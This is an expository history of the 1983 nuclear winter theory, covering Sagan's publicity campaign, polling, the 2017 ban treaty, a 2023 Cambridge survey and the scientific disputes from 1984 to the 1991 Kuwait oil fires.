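Estimates of the magazine's reach range from 10 million to 80 million. Smithsonian magazine says more than 10 million Americans received it, and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 10 million in *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*. The history blog All Our Yesterdays, in *October 30, 1983* (2023), quotes an account that gives more than 20 million readers. Martin gives a circulation of 30 million. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the theory, cites a claimed readership of 50 million, and Powell puts the number of readers at 80 million.

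Much of the gap probably comes from confusing copies with readers. Several people in a household may read the same Sunday paper. At about two readers per copy, 20 to 30 million copies would reach roughly 40 to 60 million readers. That makes Martin's figure plausible for copies and 50 million the best available figure for readers. The 50 million is an unaudited estimate from secondary accounts, and it counts all the magazine's readers, some of whom will have skipped the article.

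### The conference and the link with Moscow

The Conference on the Long-Term Worldwide Biological Consequences of Nuclear War opened the next day, Halloween, at the Sheraton Washington Hotel and ran until 1 November. Powell counts 500 participants and 100 representatives of the media. *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, in Time, put attendance at about 600, possibly by adding the two groups together. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who attended, recalled few empty chairs and very many television cameras in *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*. He added that much of the audience got the message on the first day and skipped the second, when panels went through the analysis in more detail.

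Sagan presented the climate calculation and Ehrlich the biology. A 90-minute satellite link then connected the hall to scientists in Moscow, four of whom told the conference that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. For a lay audience this was persuasive in a way that another American study wouldn't have been, because scientists from both sides were publicly agreeing about what a war would do even though relations between their governments were very bad.

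Like Sagan's team, the National Center for Atmospheric Research courted reporters. It issued a press notice, *Aftermath of nuclear war tip sheet*, with telephone numbers for its experts, including Curt Covey and Starley Thompson, who were already modeling how a nuclear war would affect the climate.

The steering committee had ruled out discussion of strategy and politics because it felt they would "detract from the central scientific message". The rule proved hard to keep when Nader asked Sagan whether a successful first strike would amount to suicide for the attacker. Sagan at first declined to discuss policy at length. When Nader pressed him, he answered that if "Nation A" made an effective first strike on the weapons of "Nation B", there was an excellent chance that Nation A had killed itself even if nobody fired back.

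Martin uses this exchange to argue that separating science from policy was partly a way to protect the scientists' credibility. They were hard to attack on atmospheric science, but they had no formal training in strategy and no access to secret plans. He says that by choosing which facts to present, they could steer an audience toward a policy without endorsing it themselves. That doesn't make the facts wrong, but it means the audience heard a case for disarmament without the competing arguments that an open policy debate would have included.

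Disarmament groups saw the value of this at once. Randall Kehler, national coordinator of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, told Time that the study "cannot be written off as the rhetoric of antinuke activists". Time also quoted Teller calling the projections "premature" and reported that his associates at Livermore thought the case might be overstated by a factor of two or three.

### *The Day After* and the papers in December

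Three weeks later, on 20 November, the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack seen from the American Midwest. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, shot it mainly in Lawrence, Kansas, a town with missile silos nearby. He wanted to show the war as ordinary people would experience it, so he included no scenes in the White House or the Kremlin. He also left out all music after the opening credits to make the film seem more real. About 100 million people watched. ABC handed out half a million viewing guides beforehand, and peace groups organised public screenings and discussions.

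ABC first approached Meyer about the film in May 1982, before the public had heard of nuclear winter, so the film did not grow out of the TTAPS study. But it gave Sagan an enormous audience, because he took part in the studio discussion that ABC aired afterward. In the best-known moment, preserved by the documentary producer Retro Report, Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000, each worried about who was ahead. The comparison was about the size of the arsenals and did not depend on a climate model, so the coverage of those weeks mixed the new finding with much older fears.

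*Science* published the two papers on 23 December. Sagan's essay on what the finding meant for nuclear policy came out in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs* and still cited the *Science* papers as "in press". He opened it by accepting that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims about smaller matters. He wrote the essay for officials and strategists, and thanked many people, including Teller, for discussing or reviewing a draft.

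### Why the message spread

Campaigners usually start with victims, but nuclear winter had none, so the scientists and their publicists found other ways to make the calculation vivid. The first was the name. Turco's phrase described a result about optical depth and surface temperature in terms of something that anyone from a cold country had felt, and it was easier to use in conversation than the full title of Sagan's paper. The journalist Andrew Revkin, who covered the theory in the 1980s, told Retro Report that "even the verbiage is portentous". But the name also led people to expect one particular outcome, so a finding of moderate cooling, or of severe cooling only in some regions, would sound like a refutation of "winter" even if it still meant failed harvests.

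Nuclear winter could not be photographed, so paintings and film showed the public what it might look like. Besides the *Parade* paintings, Sagan helped to make a short film, *The World After Nuclear War*, in which he narrated the failure of the world's food supply. But an artist has to choose one outcome and cannot easily paint a range of possible temperatures. The pictures showed the severe cases without the conditions they depended on.

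The predicted harm also reached everyone. Earlier warnings had left open the possibility that some people in the Southern Hemisphere would be safe. Sagan wrote in *Parade* that heated smoke would drift across the equator, so flying to New Zealand in a crisis would no longer offer much protection. At the conference he stressed the danger to "nations far removed from the conflict". People closer to the targets could no longer expect a well-stocked shelter to get them through the war.

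Sagan was probably the campaign's greatest asset. He was famous enough for comedians to parody him, he had won a Pulitzer Prize, and he was used to explaining planets to non-scientists. The World (2016), an American radio programme, attributes much of the theory's weight to its coming from Sagan and other scientists rather than from military officials or policy experts. He also gave the campaign much of his time. At a planning meeting for the Galileo space probe in the early 1980s, he told colleagues not to expect much of him for a year or so because he was busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust".

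Relying on one famous person led the public to associate nuclear winter with Sagan alone, and opinions about him affected opinions about the physics. The Independent Institute still calls him the "main author", although Turco led the study. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. described Sagan as "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". Other scientists resented that he used his fame for advocacy. These attacks were not evidence against the smoke estimates, but people who could not check the estimates had to judge by the person presenting them.

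Martin points out that journalists were receptive because predictions of doom make good news stories and the freeze movement had made criticism of nuclear policy respectable. He found that the more extreme claims of freezing, darkness and extinction got far more coverage than the limitations of the models. Michael MacCracken, who modelled the climate effects at the time, told Retro Report that the effects were important but that "it didn't have to be quite hyped so much".

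### Publicity ahead of publication

Critics objected that the publicity campaign was paid for and launched before the study had appeared. The *Reason* article called this "very unusual" and likened it to stock-market manipulation. It claimed, without offering evidence, that most scientists agreed. In 1986 Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, went further in *The National Interest* and the *Wall Street Journal*, charging that the study had sidestepped peer review and that its promoters had advertised "mere conjecture as hard fact".

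The group replied that the work had already been reviewed. Almost 100 scientists had examined it in April, six months before the conference, and *Science* had accepted the paper through its normal process. This rebuts the narrow charge that the group avoided review altogether, since the study received scrutiny from more experts before publication than most papers ever do.

The private review is a weaker answer to the complaint about timing, because reviewers catch only the errors they happen to notice. Publication lets anyone check the work, including people whom the organisers would not have invited. For almost eight weeks, critics such as Teller had to respond to magazine articles and press reports without a published paper. The delay might have mattered less if the group had released a full technical version on the day of the conference.

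The review also became part of the publicity. Sagan told *Parade* readers that "more than 100 scientists" had scrutinised the results and that the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon". A news clip in the Retro Report documentary shows that ABC presented the warning the next day as the joint conclusion of Sagan and "more than 100 other scientists", which made reviewers who had looked for mistakes sound like co-authors.

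The later quarrel reflected badly on both sides. Seitz quoted eminent physicists who had supposedly dismissed the study in private, and Martin wrote to several of them to check the quotations.

- Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said what Seitz attributed to him, though he couldn't prove it.
- Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was accurate.
- Victor Weisskopf thought that he might have called the science "unreliable", where Seitz had him calling it "terrible".
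- Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug".

Turco dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant who had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found at least some of this inaccurate. The dispute had moved from the amount of smoke to who counted as a scientist. Newspaper readers could follow that more easily, but they learned nothing about the climate from it.

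### What opinion polls showed

The polls don't clearly show whether the campaign changed minds. Powell found in American survey data from the 1980s that the expectation of a nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling by the time of *Parade* and *The Day After*. Powell suggests that the public may have reached a saturation point, and that worries about jobs and the economy shaped how people responded.

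These figures do not show that the campaign failed, because they measure how likely people thought a war was. Sagan argued that a war would be worse than people thought, not that it was more likely. Someone could accept all of his results and conclude that leaders would now be more careful. A better test would compare polls from before and after October 1983 on what people expected to happen after a war, but Powell's headline finding does not include that comparison. Even those polls might have shown little change if, as Martin argues, most people already expected the worst.

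Powell also draws on a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman, which used surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They distinguished "nuclear concern", or frequent worry about the risk of war, from "nuclear despair", the belief that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. Students high in concern tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics. Those high in despair tended to be neither, and were more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities.

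The study can't show that despair made the students withdraw, since teenagers who were already unhappy and isolated may simply have expected the worst. Still, despair was a real risk for the 1983 campaign, which warned of an extreme harm and gave ordinary people very little to do about it. At the conference an Indonesian member of parliament, J. Salatun, told Sagan that "all we can do is pray" and prepare for the worst. Sagan replied that he could do a lot more than pray, but by Powell's account he suggested nothing concrete.

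### The humanitarian campaign and the ban treaty

A later campaign against nuclear weapons combined climate projections with witness testimony. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) dates its start to 2010, when many states without nuclear weapons became more confrontational about disarmament. They attacked the logic of deterrence directly and built their case on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three international conferences on those consequences in 2013 and 2014. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and people from places affected by nuclear testing described what had happened to them, and scientists presented projections of famine after a regional nuclear war.

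In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use them. Ross calls the prospect of severe climatic disruption "an important rationale" for the states that signed.

The survivors gave the campaign evidence that Sagan had lacked, because the harm they described didn't depend on modelling assumptions. But each had experienced the effects on one city or one test site, and a government far from any likely target could feel sympathy without feeling threatened. The famine projections gave such a government a direct interest in other countries' arsenals. The treaty's preamble covers both kinds of harm. It refers to the suffering of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of the 1945 bombings, and of people affected by tests, and it lists the environment and food security among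 the things that nuclear weapons endanger across borders. It doesn't mention nuclear winter or the climate by name.

How much the projections added is uncertain. Delegates also heard that no relief organisation could cope with even a single nuclear explosion over a city, an argument that does not depend on climate models. The campaign mainly persuaded states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations, and none of them has joined the treaty. Ross notes that essentially all of them are now modernising or expanding their arsenals.

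### The 2023 Cambridge survey

Forty years after the *Parade* article, Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge tested how a short explanation of nuclear winter affects people's views. On 25 January 2023, eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he surveyed 3,000 people online, half in Britain and half in the United States. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) describes the survey, which recruited participants through Prolific, a company that keeps a pool of volunteers for online studies.

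In each country, 750 people first rated how much they knew about nuclear winter and estimated how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation in a major war between the United States and Russia. They then had one minute to look at two graphics based on a 2022 study of famine after nuclear war, with a note that scientists still disputed the scale. The other 750, a control group, did none of this.

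Everyone then read two invented news reports from July 2023. In the first, Ukrainian missiles hit targets deep inside Russia. In the second, Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over largely rural Ukraine and killed at least 15,000 people. Participants rated five possible responses on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. The options were a nuclear strike on Russia, non-nuclear strikes on Russian forces in Ukraine and Crimea, a large increase in military supplies, global sanctions, and a ceasefire ultimatum.

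Few people claimed to know much about the subject. The largest group in both countries knew it from the 1980s.

| Share claiming good knowledge of nuclear winter from | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Debates in the 1980s | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Recent media or culture | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Recent academic studies | 1.6% | 5.2% |

These figures count only people near the top of a sliding scale, and many of the others may have had a vague idea of nuclear winter. The university's press release, *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023), gives the impression that the figures cover everyone who had heard of it from each source, which would be a much bleaker result.

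In both Britain and the United States, fewer than one in five people supported a nuclear strike on Russia, and fewer than one in twenty strongly supported one. Some 84 percent of people in Britain and 78 percent in the United States supported sanctions. Support for the strike was lower among people who had seen the graphics.

| Supporters of nuclear retaliation | Control group | Shown the graphics | Difference |
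|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | −3.6 points |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | −2.9 points |
| US Democratic voters | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) | −8.8 points |
| British Conservative voters | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) | −11.0 points |

Ingram reports the national differences as relative falls of 16 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Britain, and the differences within parties as falls of 36 percent among Democrats and 33 percent among Conservatives. These percentages sound larger than the absolute change in the national results, which was about three people in every hundred.

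He also describes all the results as statistically significant at the 95 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in twenty. Neither country's result meets that threshold separately. On a standard two-sided test, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the American one about one time in thirteen, and at least as large as the British one about one time in seven. The combined result does meet the threshold. Support across both countries fell from 315 of 1,500 people to 266 of 1,500, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in forty.

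The fall in support is statistically strongest among Democrats. Among all other Americans, the number of supporters rose from 62 in the control group to 65 among those who saw the graphics, so the whole American effect came from Democrats. They may have been more open to the message, or the split may be partly an accident of dividing the sample into smaller groups. Ingram does not say whether he chose these groups before seeing the results, and ScienceAlert noted that the report had not been peer reviewed.

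It is also unclear which part of the experience changed people's answers. The informed group had seen the graphics, but they had also just estimated the death toll of an all-out war, and that alone might make someone warier of escalation. Ingram asked participants how far the fear of a global famine had influenced them, but he did not publish their answers, which could have shown what made the difference. He also did not survey the participants again to see whether the effect lasted beyond the few minutes of the survey.

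## How scientists disputed the result between 1984 and 1991

Scientists began disputing the result within weeks of the two *Science* papers, and Ingram's graphics still mentioned the dispute in 2023. Climate modellers repeated the calculation with better models and mostly got less cooling. Other scientists and writers doubted that the TTAPS calculation was credible at all, and a few asked why anyone had made it.

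### Adding winds and oceans

Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published the first major revision in *Nature* in March 1984. They used a general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move through it. In 1988, Muench, Banta and colleagues reviewed this and later experiments for the US Air Force in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*.

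Covey's group simulated an even layer of smoke around the Northern Hemisphere between 30 and 60 degrees north, from 1 to 11 kilometres up. The layer absorbed about 95 percent of direct sunlight when the sun was overhead. Ten to 15 days after the start of a July war, land in that band was on average about 25°C colder than normal. Most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees was below freezing, but western Europe and the western United States cooled much less.

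The smoke in these runs could not move. In 1985 Thompson adapted the part of the model that transports water vapour to transport smoke too. He simulated the release of 180 million tonnes of smoke over the industrial regions of NATO and the Warsaw Pact during two days. Sunlight warmed the smoke, which rose above 20 kilometres and drifted as far as 30 degrees south. The smoke thinned as it spread, but the July cooling was still 23°C.

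Thompson's model had no rain to wash the smoke out. Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory included rain in their model, in a study published in 1986. They first tested the model with particles that absorbed no sunlight, and these disappeared at a rate that agreed well with estimates based on observations. When they simulated the release of 170 million tonnes of soot in July, the land cooled by about 20°C over the first two weeks.

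### Why the cooling shrank

Oceans account for much of the difference from the 1983 result. They hardly cool in a few weeks, and winds carry some of their heat ashore. TTAPS's one-dimensional model left out this effect. In 1984 Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl obtained a cooling of about 40°C with less smoke than TTAPS, but their model was also one-dimensional, so it could not show how the oceans would change the result.

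The sea's warmth helped coasts most, but Covey's group found that mild sea air also travelled far inland above the surface and then mixed downwards. The strength of this mixing was uncertain. When researchers set up another model, from Oregon State University, to imitate Covey's runs, the simulated land cooled about 7°C more. They attributed most of the difference to weaker downward mixing in their model.

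The season of the war mattered even more. TTAPS had missed this because it used sunlight averaged over the year. Covey's group found an average cooling of 18°C for a war in April and 4°C for one in January.

Rain removed 40 percent of the soot in the first six days of the Los Alamos July run, but then almost stopped working. By that time the soot had risen and heated the air around it, by as much as 100°C at 15 kilometres above the Arctic. Warm air above cooler air is stable, and the air around the soot was also too dry for rain clouds to form. After 40 days, 36 percent of the soot remained, and only about 0.6 percent of that was disappearing each day. In the January run, the weaker sun lifted less soot above the rain, and 14 percent remained.

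Rain therefore weakened the early darkness, but soot that the rain did not remove could last for months. Thompson and Malone's group had confirmed Sagan's suspicion that smoke would dry the upper air and so remain there longer.

The early three-dimensional models also left out the infrared radiation that smoke absorbs and gives off. Warm smoke sends some of this heat down to the ground. Using a one-dimensional model, V. Ramaswamy and Jeffrey Kiehl found that including this radiation reduced the cooling by about 7°C. They also calculated that smoke would block less sunlight if its particles stuck together. Half a gram of very fine smoke over each square metre let through 2 percent of normal sunlight, while the same mass in particles ten times wider let through 17 percent.

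Some corrections increased the predicted cooling. Ramaswamy and Kiehl found that dust from ground-level explosions increased the cooling in their model from 32 to 40°C, although they assumed about three times as much dust as the National Research Council had suggested.

### The assessments and "nuclear autumn"

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, assembled 18 scientists at the Pentagon's request, and they published their report in December 1984. Its baseline was a 6,500-megaton war that produced about 180 million tonnes of smoke, the amount Thompson then used. According to the *Reason* article, by the physician Howard Maccabee, the panel calculated that such a war could block 99 percent of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere within days.

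Sagan treated the report as an endorsement. NBC also announced that the panel "agreed with Sagan", as a news clip in Retro Report's documentary shows. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, objected in a letter to the *New York Times* that the report had "emphasized the very large uncertainties plaguing all calculations of this phenomenon". Sagan could fairly say that the panel took the danger seriously, but it had not declared the matter settled.

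The SCOPE assessment followed in January 1986, bringing in scientists from many countries and reviewing the new three-dimensional model runs. Muench and colleagues caution that such assessments consulted many of the same experts. They advise reading the reports as successive summaries of the best available information, so the number that took nuclear winter seriously is a poor measure of how much independent evidence there was.

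Thompson and Schneider published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1986. Their model now included rain, clumping particles, scattered light, infrared radiation and some dust. It gave much less cooling for the same amount of soot, and the infrared effects alone made the surface about 6°C warmer. They thought the likely outcome resembled autumn more than winter, and the result became known as "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall".

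The essay was a reply to Sagan's in the same journal and left out most of the technical detail, which Thompson and two colleagues published in 1987. So this revision also reached policymakers before other scientists could examine it in full.

The TTAPS group published its reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*, in 1990. By then the researchers could draw on three-dimensional models, and they kept their main conclusion. Scouras and colleagues report that the improved models of the early 1990s still predicted average land cooling of 10 to 20°C, as well as colder oceans, more sea ice and the collapse of monsoons.

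The table gives the main results. Unless otherwise noted, the cooling figures are for land between 30 and 60 degrees north in about the first two weeks after a July war.

| Study | Smoke | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 baseline | 225 million tonnes | About 35°C, with yearly average sunlight and no heat from the sea |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Fixed layer, absorption optical depth of 3 | 25°C |
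| National Research Council, 1984 | 180 million tonnes | Up to 99% of sunlight blocked |
| Thompson, 1985 | 60, 180 and 540 million tonnes | 14, 23 and 26°C |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | 60, 170 and 500 million tonnes | 10, 20 and 30°C |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Several amounts, including 60 million tonnes | Roughly 5 to 10°C, the range Turco discussed in his reply |
| TTAPS reappraisal, 1990 | Review of several models | 10 to 20°C on average in studies of the early 1990s |

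Thompson's runs are also evidence against a sharp threshold. Tripling the smoke from 60 to 180 million tonnes added 9°C of cooling, and tripling it again added only 3°C. He and Schneider rejected a threshold because the cooling varied so much from place to place and because nobody could know which targets a war would hit.

Estimates of the smoke were also changing. At a conference at NASA's Ames Research Center in February 1986, researchers presented new figures for the fuel in cities, some as low as a third of earlier estimates. But *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), published in *Nature* that November, concluded that the published smoke estimates still allowed either fairly minor or massive effects on the climate. Better climate models could not settle the matter while the amount of smoke was so uncertain.

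### A milder result reported as a refutation

Thompson and Schneider made one strong negative claim, that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original theory now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". They meant outcomes such as human extinction, but many readers thought they meant nuclear winter as a whole.

The next issue of *Foreign Affairs* carried three letters about the essay. George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called its modelling the most impressive they had seen. They suggested that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a name, since 60 million tonnes of smoke was perhaps the most reasonable estimate. They thought the climate effects were much smaller than the war's other effects and even distracted from them.

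Turco didn't dispute the new results, but he pointed out that a summer cooling of 5 to 10°C would still severely damage farming. Sagan complained that the essay's chart showed his group's land temperatures without the correction for oceans that the group had discussed in its paper. He also thought the new model placed the smoke too low and let rain remove it too early.

Thompson and Schneider answered that the gap would remain large even after the ocean correction. But they also disagreed with Rathjens and Siegel, who saw little danger in a cooling of 3.5°C between 10 and 30 degrees north. They wrote that the model might be wrong and that a disrupted monsoon could cause mass starvation. They were willing to keep the name "nuclear winter" if it also covered the darkness, fallout and air pollution after a war.

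Russell Seitz (1986) wrote in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 5 November, that the theory had been "laid to rest" alongside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He opened with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. The *Nature* paper published the same month still allowed for massive effects.

In December 1986 CBS reported that some scientists now expected a nuclear fall, "severe, but survivable". Thompson said on the programme that nothing in the simulations made him think human extinction was a real possibility. The programme represented his position accurately, but viewers could misunderstand it because "survivable" referred to the species and gave little idea of how many people would starve. Martin confirms that Thompson and Schneider resisted the view that their work had overturned the basic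 case. MacCracken told Retro Report that the change was one of "nuance and intensity", with huge effects on farming still possible. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, thought that much of the public concluded that the danger had been exaggerated and they need not worry.

In 1983, Sagan and Ehrlich had made this reading easier by linking the physics to extinction. When other scientists rejected the extinction claim, the more modest prediction of failed harvests also lost credibility, although the new results supported it.

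### The critics' scientific objections

John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published a sceptical commentary in the same issue as the 1984 paper by Covey's group. His best point was that TTAPS had not yet published the promised detailed discussion of its assumptions, so other scientists couldn't check them properly. He also thought that such a simple climate model probably exaggerated the cold. Covey's group had addressed only the second weakness, and Maddox noted that the group's model still had no way to remove smoke. Several years later, Muench and colleagues wrote that Maddox's doubts about calculating the severity of a nuclear winter were still almost as valid as when he published them.

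Edward Teller made a broader case in *Nature* that August. He argued that much of the smoke might disappear in the two weeks before it spread widely, and that the smoke from burning oil products was particularly uncertain. He also pointed out that Covey's group had found cooling 2 to 10 times smaller than TTAPS had, depending on the season. Teller called the theory "dubious rather than robust", but added that "the possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded".

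Researchers kept getting different answers about how much smoke early rain would remove. In a simulation that Maccabee describes, Joyce Penner of Livermore found that half the smoke that a one-megaton explosion sent into the stratosphere soon fell back to the altitudes where weather occurs. The Air Force group ran five simulations of the clouds above burning cities, and in most of them rain removed less than 5 percent of the smoke. Researchers at the British Meteorological Office found that sun-heated smoke could create new clouds within 12 hours, but they did not model how the cloud droplets would collect smoke.

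Outdoor fires could have helped to settle this, but scientists struggled to observe them. In 1985 Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington failed to get funding for flights through forest-fire smoke. That August Turco watched a planned burn of 6.4 square kilometres of felled timber at Chapleau, Ontario. He saw a cloud form on top of the smoke and saw no rain fall from it, but he could not measure how the cloud affected the smoke particles.

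S. Fred Singer, a physicist at the University of Virginia, doubted that the ground would cool at all. He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1984, and later in *Nature* and *Science*, that smoke, dust and gases would trap heat radiating from the surface. Smouldering fires would add more heat. He also expected the particles to grow and so block less sunlight and more infrared radiation.

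Thompson, Schneider and Covey replied that their model already included the main flows of heat and still showed the land cooling. They calculated that smouldering fires would supply about 1 watt per square metre on average, compared with the 200 to 300 watts of sunlight that the smoke would remove. This was a strong answer on the fires, but Singer was partly right about infrared radiation. His critics called its effect small in 1984 and 1985, but in Thompson and Schneider's later model it reduced the cooling by several degrees. Singer had suggested that it might reverse the cooling, which it did not do.

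Cresson Kearny, a civil defence specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that rubble would bury much of the fuel in bombed cities. He also thought TTAPS had overestimated the smoke from wildfires tenfold. The TTAPS group answered that rubble had burned at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When it recalculated the wildfires, it halved the burned area but assumed that more of the fuel there would burn, so its estimate of the smoke fell only slightly.

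#### Soot and volcanic dust

Several critics compared the smoke with volcanic particles. Maccabee used the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which put about 200 million tonnes of particles into the stratosphere. That was close to the 225 million tonnes of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, yet the Northern Hemisphere's average temperature fell by only 0.4 to 0.7°C in 1816.

This comparison is weak because volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground, whereas soot absorbs it. The absorbed heat also carries soot upwards, away from the rain, while most volcanic particles slowly sink. The mass of the particles is therefore a poor guide to how much they cool the ground.

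Robert Cess of the State University of New York at Stony Brook and his colleagues tested how absorption of light by smoke affects cooling. They kept the smoke's total optical depth at 3 and changed only how much of it came from absorption. When that part rose from 0.9 to 1.5, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by 17°C instead of 11°C.

Tambora is also a poor example of a harmless event. Harvests failed in parts of Europe and New England in 1816, which became known as the "year without a summer", although Maccabee wrote that the eruption caused no lasting, widespread biological disaster. The small change in the hemisphere's average temperature did not reflect the severe summer cold in particular places.

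Maccabee's objection about gaps in the smoke was stronger. TTAPS modeled the smoke as spread evenly over the hemisphere from the start. Real smoke would begin as separate plumes, and a patchy layer always lets more sunlight through than an even layer of the same mass. Smoke did spread unevenly in the three-dimensional models, with concentrations that varied by a factor of ten or more after ten days.

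### Doubts about motive

Some critics argued that politics had shaped the science. In January 1986 Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, praised the British cloud study in *Nature* as a step towards turning nuclear winter research from political advocacy into science. He criticised other researchers for failing to quantify their uncertainties and for publicising results before peer review. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to the theory, quotes him as calling the subject "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". It also quotes Rathjens calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory".

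Schneider, Thompson and Covey rejected Emanuel's suggestion of political motives and described the British study as another step in the normal progress of research. Muench and colleagues thought Emanuel's complaint about publicity would have been fairer two years earlier, when the press was reporting work that few scientists had reviewed. When they visited four research centres in March 1984, they found general agreement that the researchers had behaved responsibly and had chosen middle values where data were lacking. The Air Force had no obvious interest in helping the disarmament movement, so this is useful evidence against the charge that the modellers had rigged their inputs, though it does not justify how Sagan and Ehrlich presented the results.

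Russell Seitz went furthest. Martin quotes him calling the study "worst-case analysis run amok" and says he treated it almost as a conspiracy by supporters of the peace movement. Russell Seitz had ties to the circle around the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank founded in 1984 by the physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz. The institute defended Reagan's missile defence programme, which Sagan opposed. According to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, a web page on the dispute, Russell was Frederick's cousin and the institute helped pay for his article. The evidence for the payment is weak because it comes from a single web page.

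Martin looked at the earlier careers of people on both sides. Ehrlich had long warned that human activity threatened the environment, and Sagan had shown similar concerns. Maddox had long attacked predictions of environmental doom. Singer had earlier done calculations that undercut warnings about supersonic aircraft and ozone, and a scientist who co-wrote the British cloud study had belonged to a team that played down the environmental effects of Concorde. Nearly all of them took the side their earlier views would suggest.

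Martin does not think this makes anyone wrong. It matters more in nuclear winter research than in most fields because so many inputs were uncertain that researchers with different expectations could each choose defensible values and reach different results. Knowing a scientist's politics may help a reader decide which assumptions to check, but the reader still has to check them.

### Possible or likely

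Many of these exchanges stemmed from a disagreement that Martin identified, over whether the scientists who gave the warning had to show that the worst case was possible or that it was likely. He adds that the critics did not build their own models, and mostly attacked the methods of existing ones and stressed their uncertainties.

The disagreement helps explain why people who said similar things about the evidence seemed bitterly opposed. Teller said that nuclear winter was dubious but not excluded. The physicist Victor Weisskopf told Martin that it was not yet proved but "rather plausible". Either statement would be enough for someone who wanted to know whether the danger was real, but not for someone who wanted a confident forecast.

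The choice of standard also affects how much new results matter. Thompson and Schneider's lower figures seriously weakened the 1983 study as an account of what would probably happen. They did less to rule out a catastrophe, because severe cold was still possible if a war produced more smoke than Thompson and Schneider assumed or if their model was wrong. To rule one out, a critic would have had to show that even the amounts of smoke in the high estimates would be harmless, and none had done so.

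There are good reasons to use both standards. Governments need to hear about unlikely disasters, while a scientist asked what a war would do should give a best estimate and its range. People go wrong when they establish a claim by the weaker standard and present it as if it had met the stronger one. Maccabee quotes Ehrlich telling the 1983 conference that there was "simply no question" about the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size, which he called catastrophic. The published calculations could support a warning that catastrophe was possible, but they were far from establishing Ehrlich's claim. Seitz made the opposite mistake when he treated unproven claims as disproved.

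### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, at the start of the war over Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, Sagan and Singer debated on the ABC programme *Nightline* what would happen if Iraq carried out its threat to burn Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that if the fires lasted for months, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. He compared the likely effects to those of Tambora. Singer expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres and rain to wash it out within three to five days.

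By the end of February retreating Iraqi forces had set more than 600 wells alight, and firefighters put out the last one in November. This time Hobbs had aircraft, and he and Lawrence Radke led flights through the smoke that spring. They published the results in *Science* in 1992. The fires burned about 4.6 million barrels of oil and gave off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf.

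Most of the smoke rose to about 3 kilometres, and some reached about 6. That was several times higher than Singer had predicted, but far below the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 15 kilometres or more in that region. Hobbs and Radke judged that the global effects were probably insignificant. The fires had produced less smoke than expected, and the smoke was less black, stayed low and did not last long in the air.

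Singer misjudged how high the smoke would rise, but he was right about the outcome. Sagan acknowledged his own mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and temperatures over the Gulf had dropped 4 to 6°C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared.

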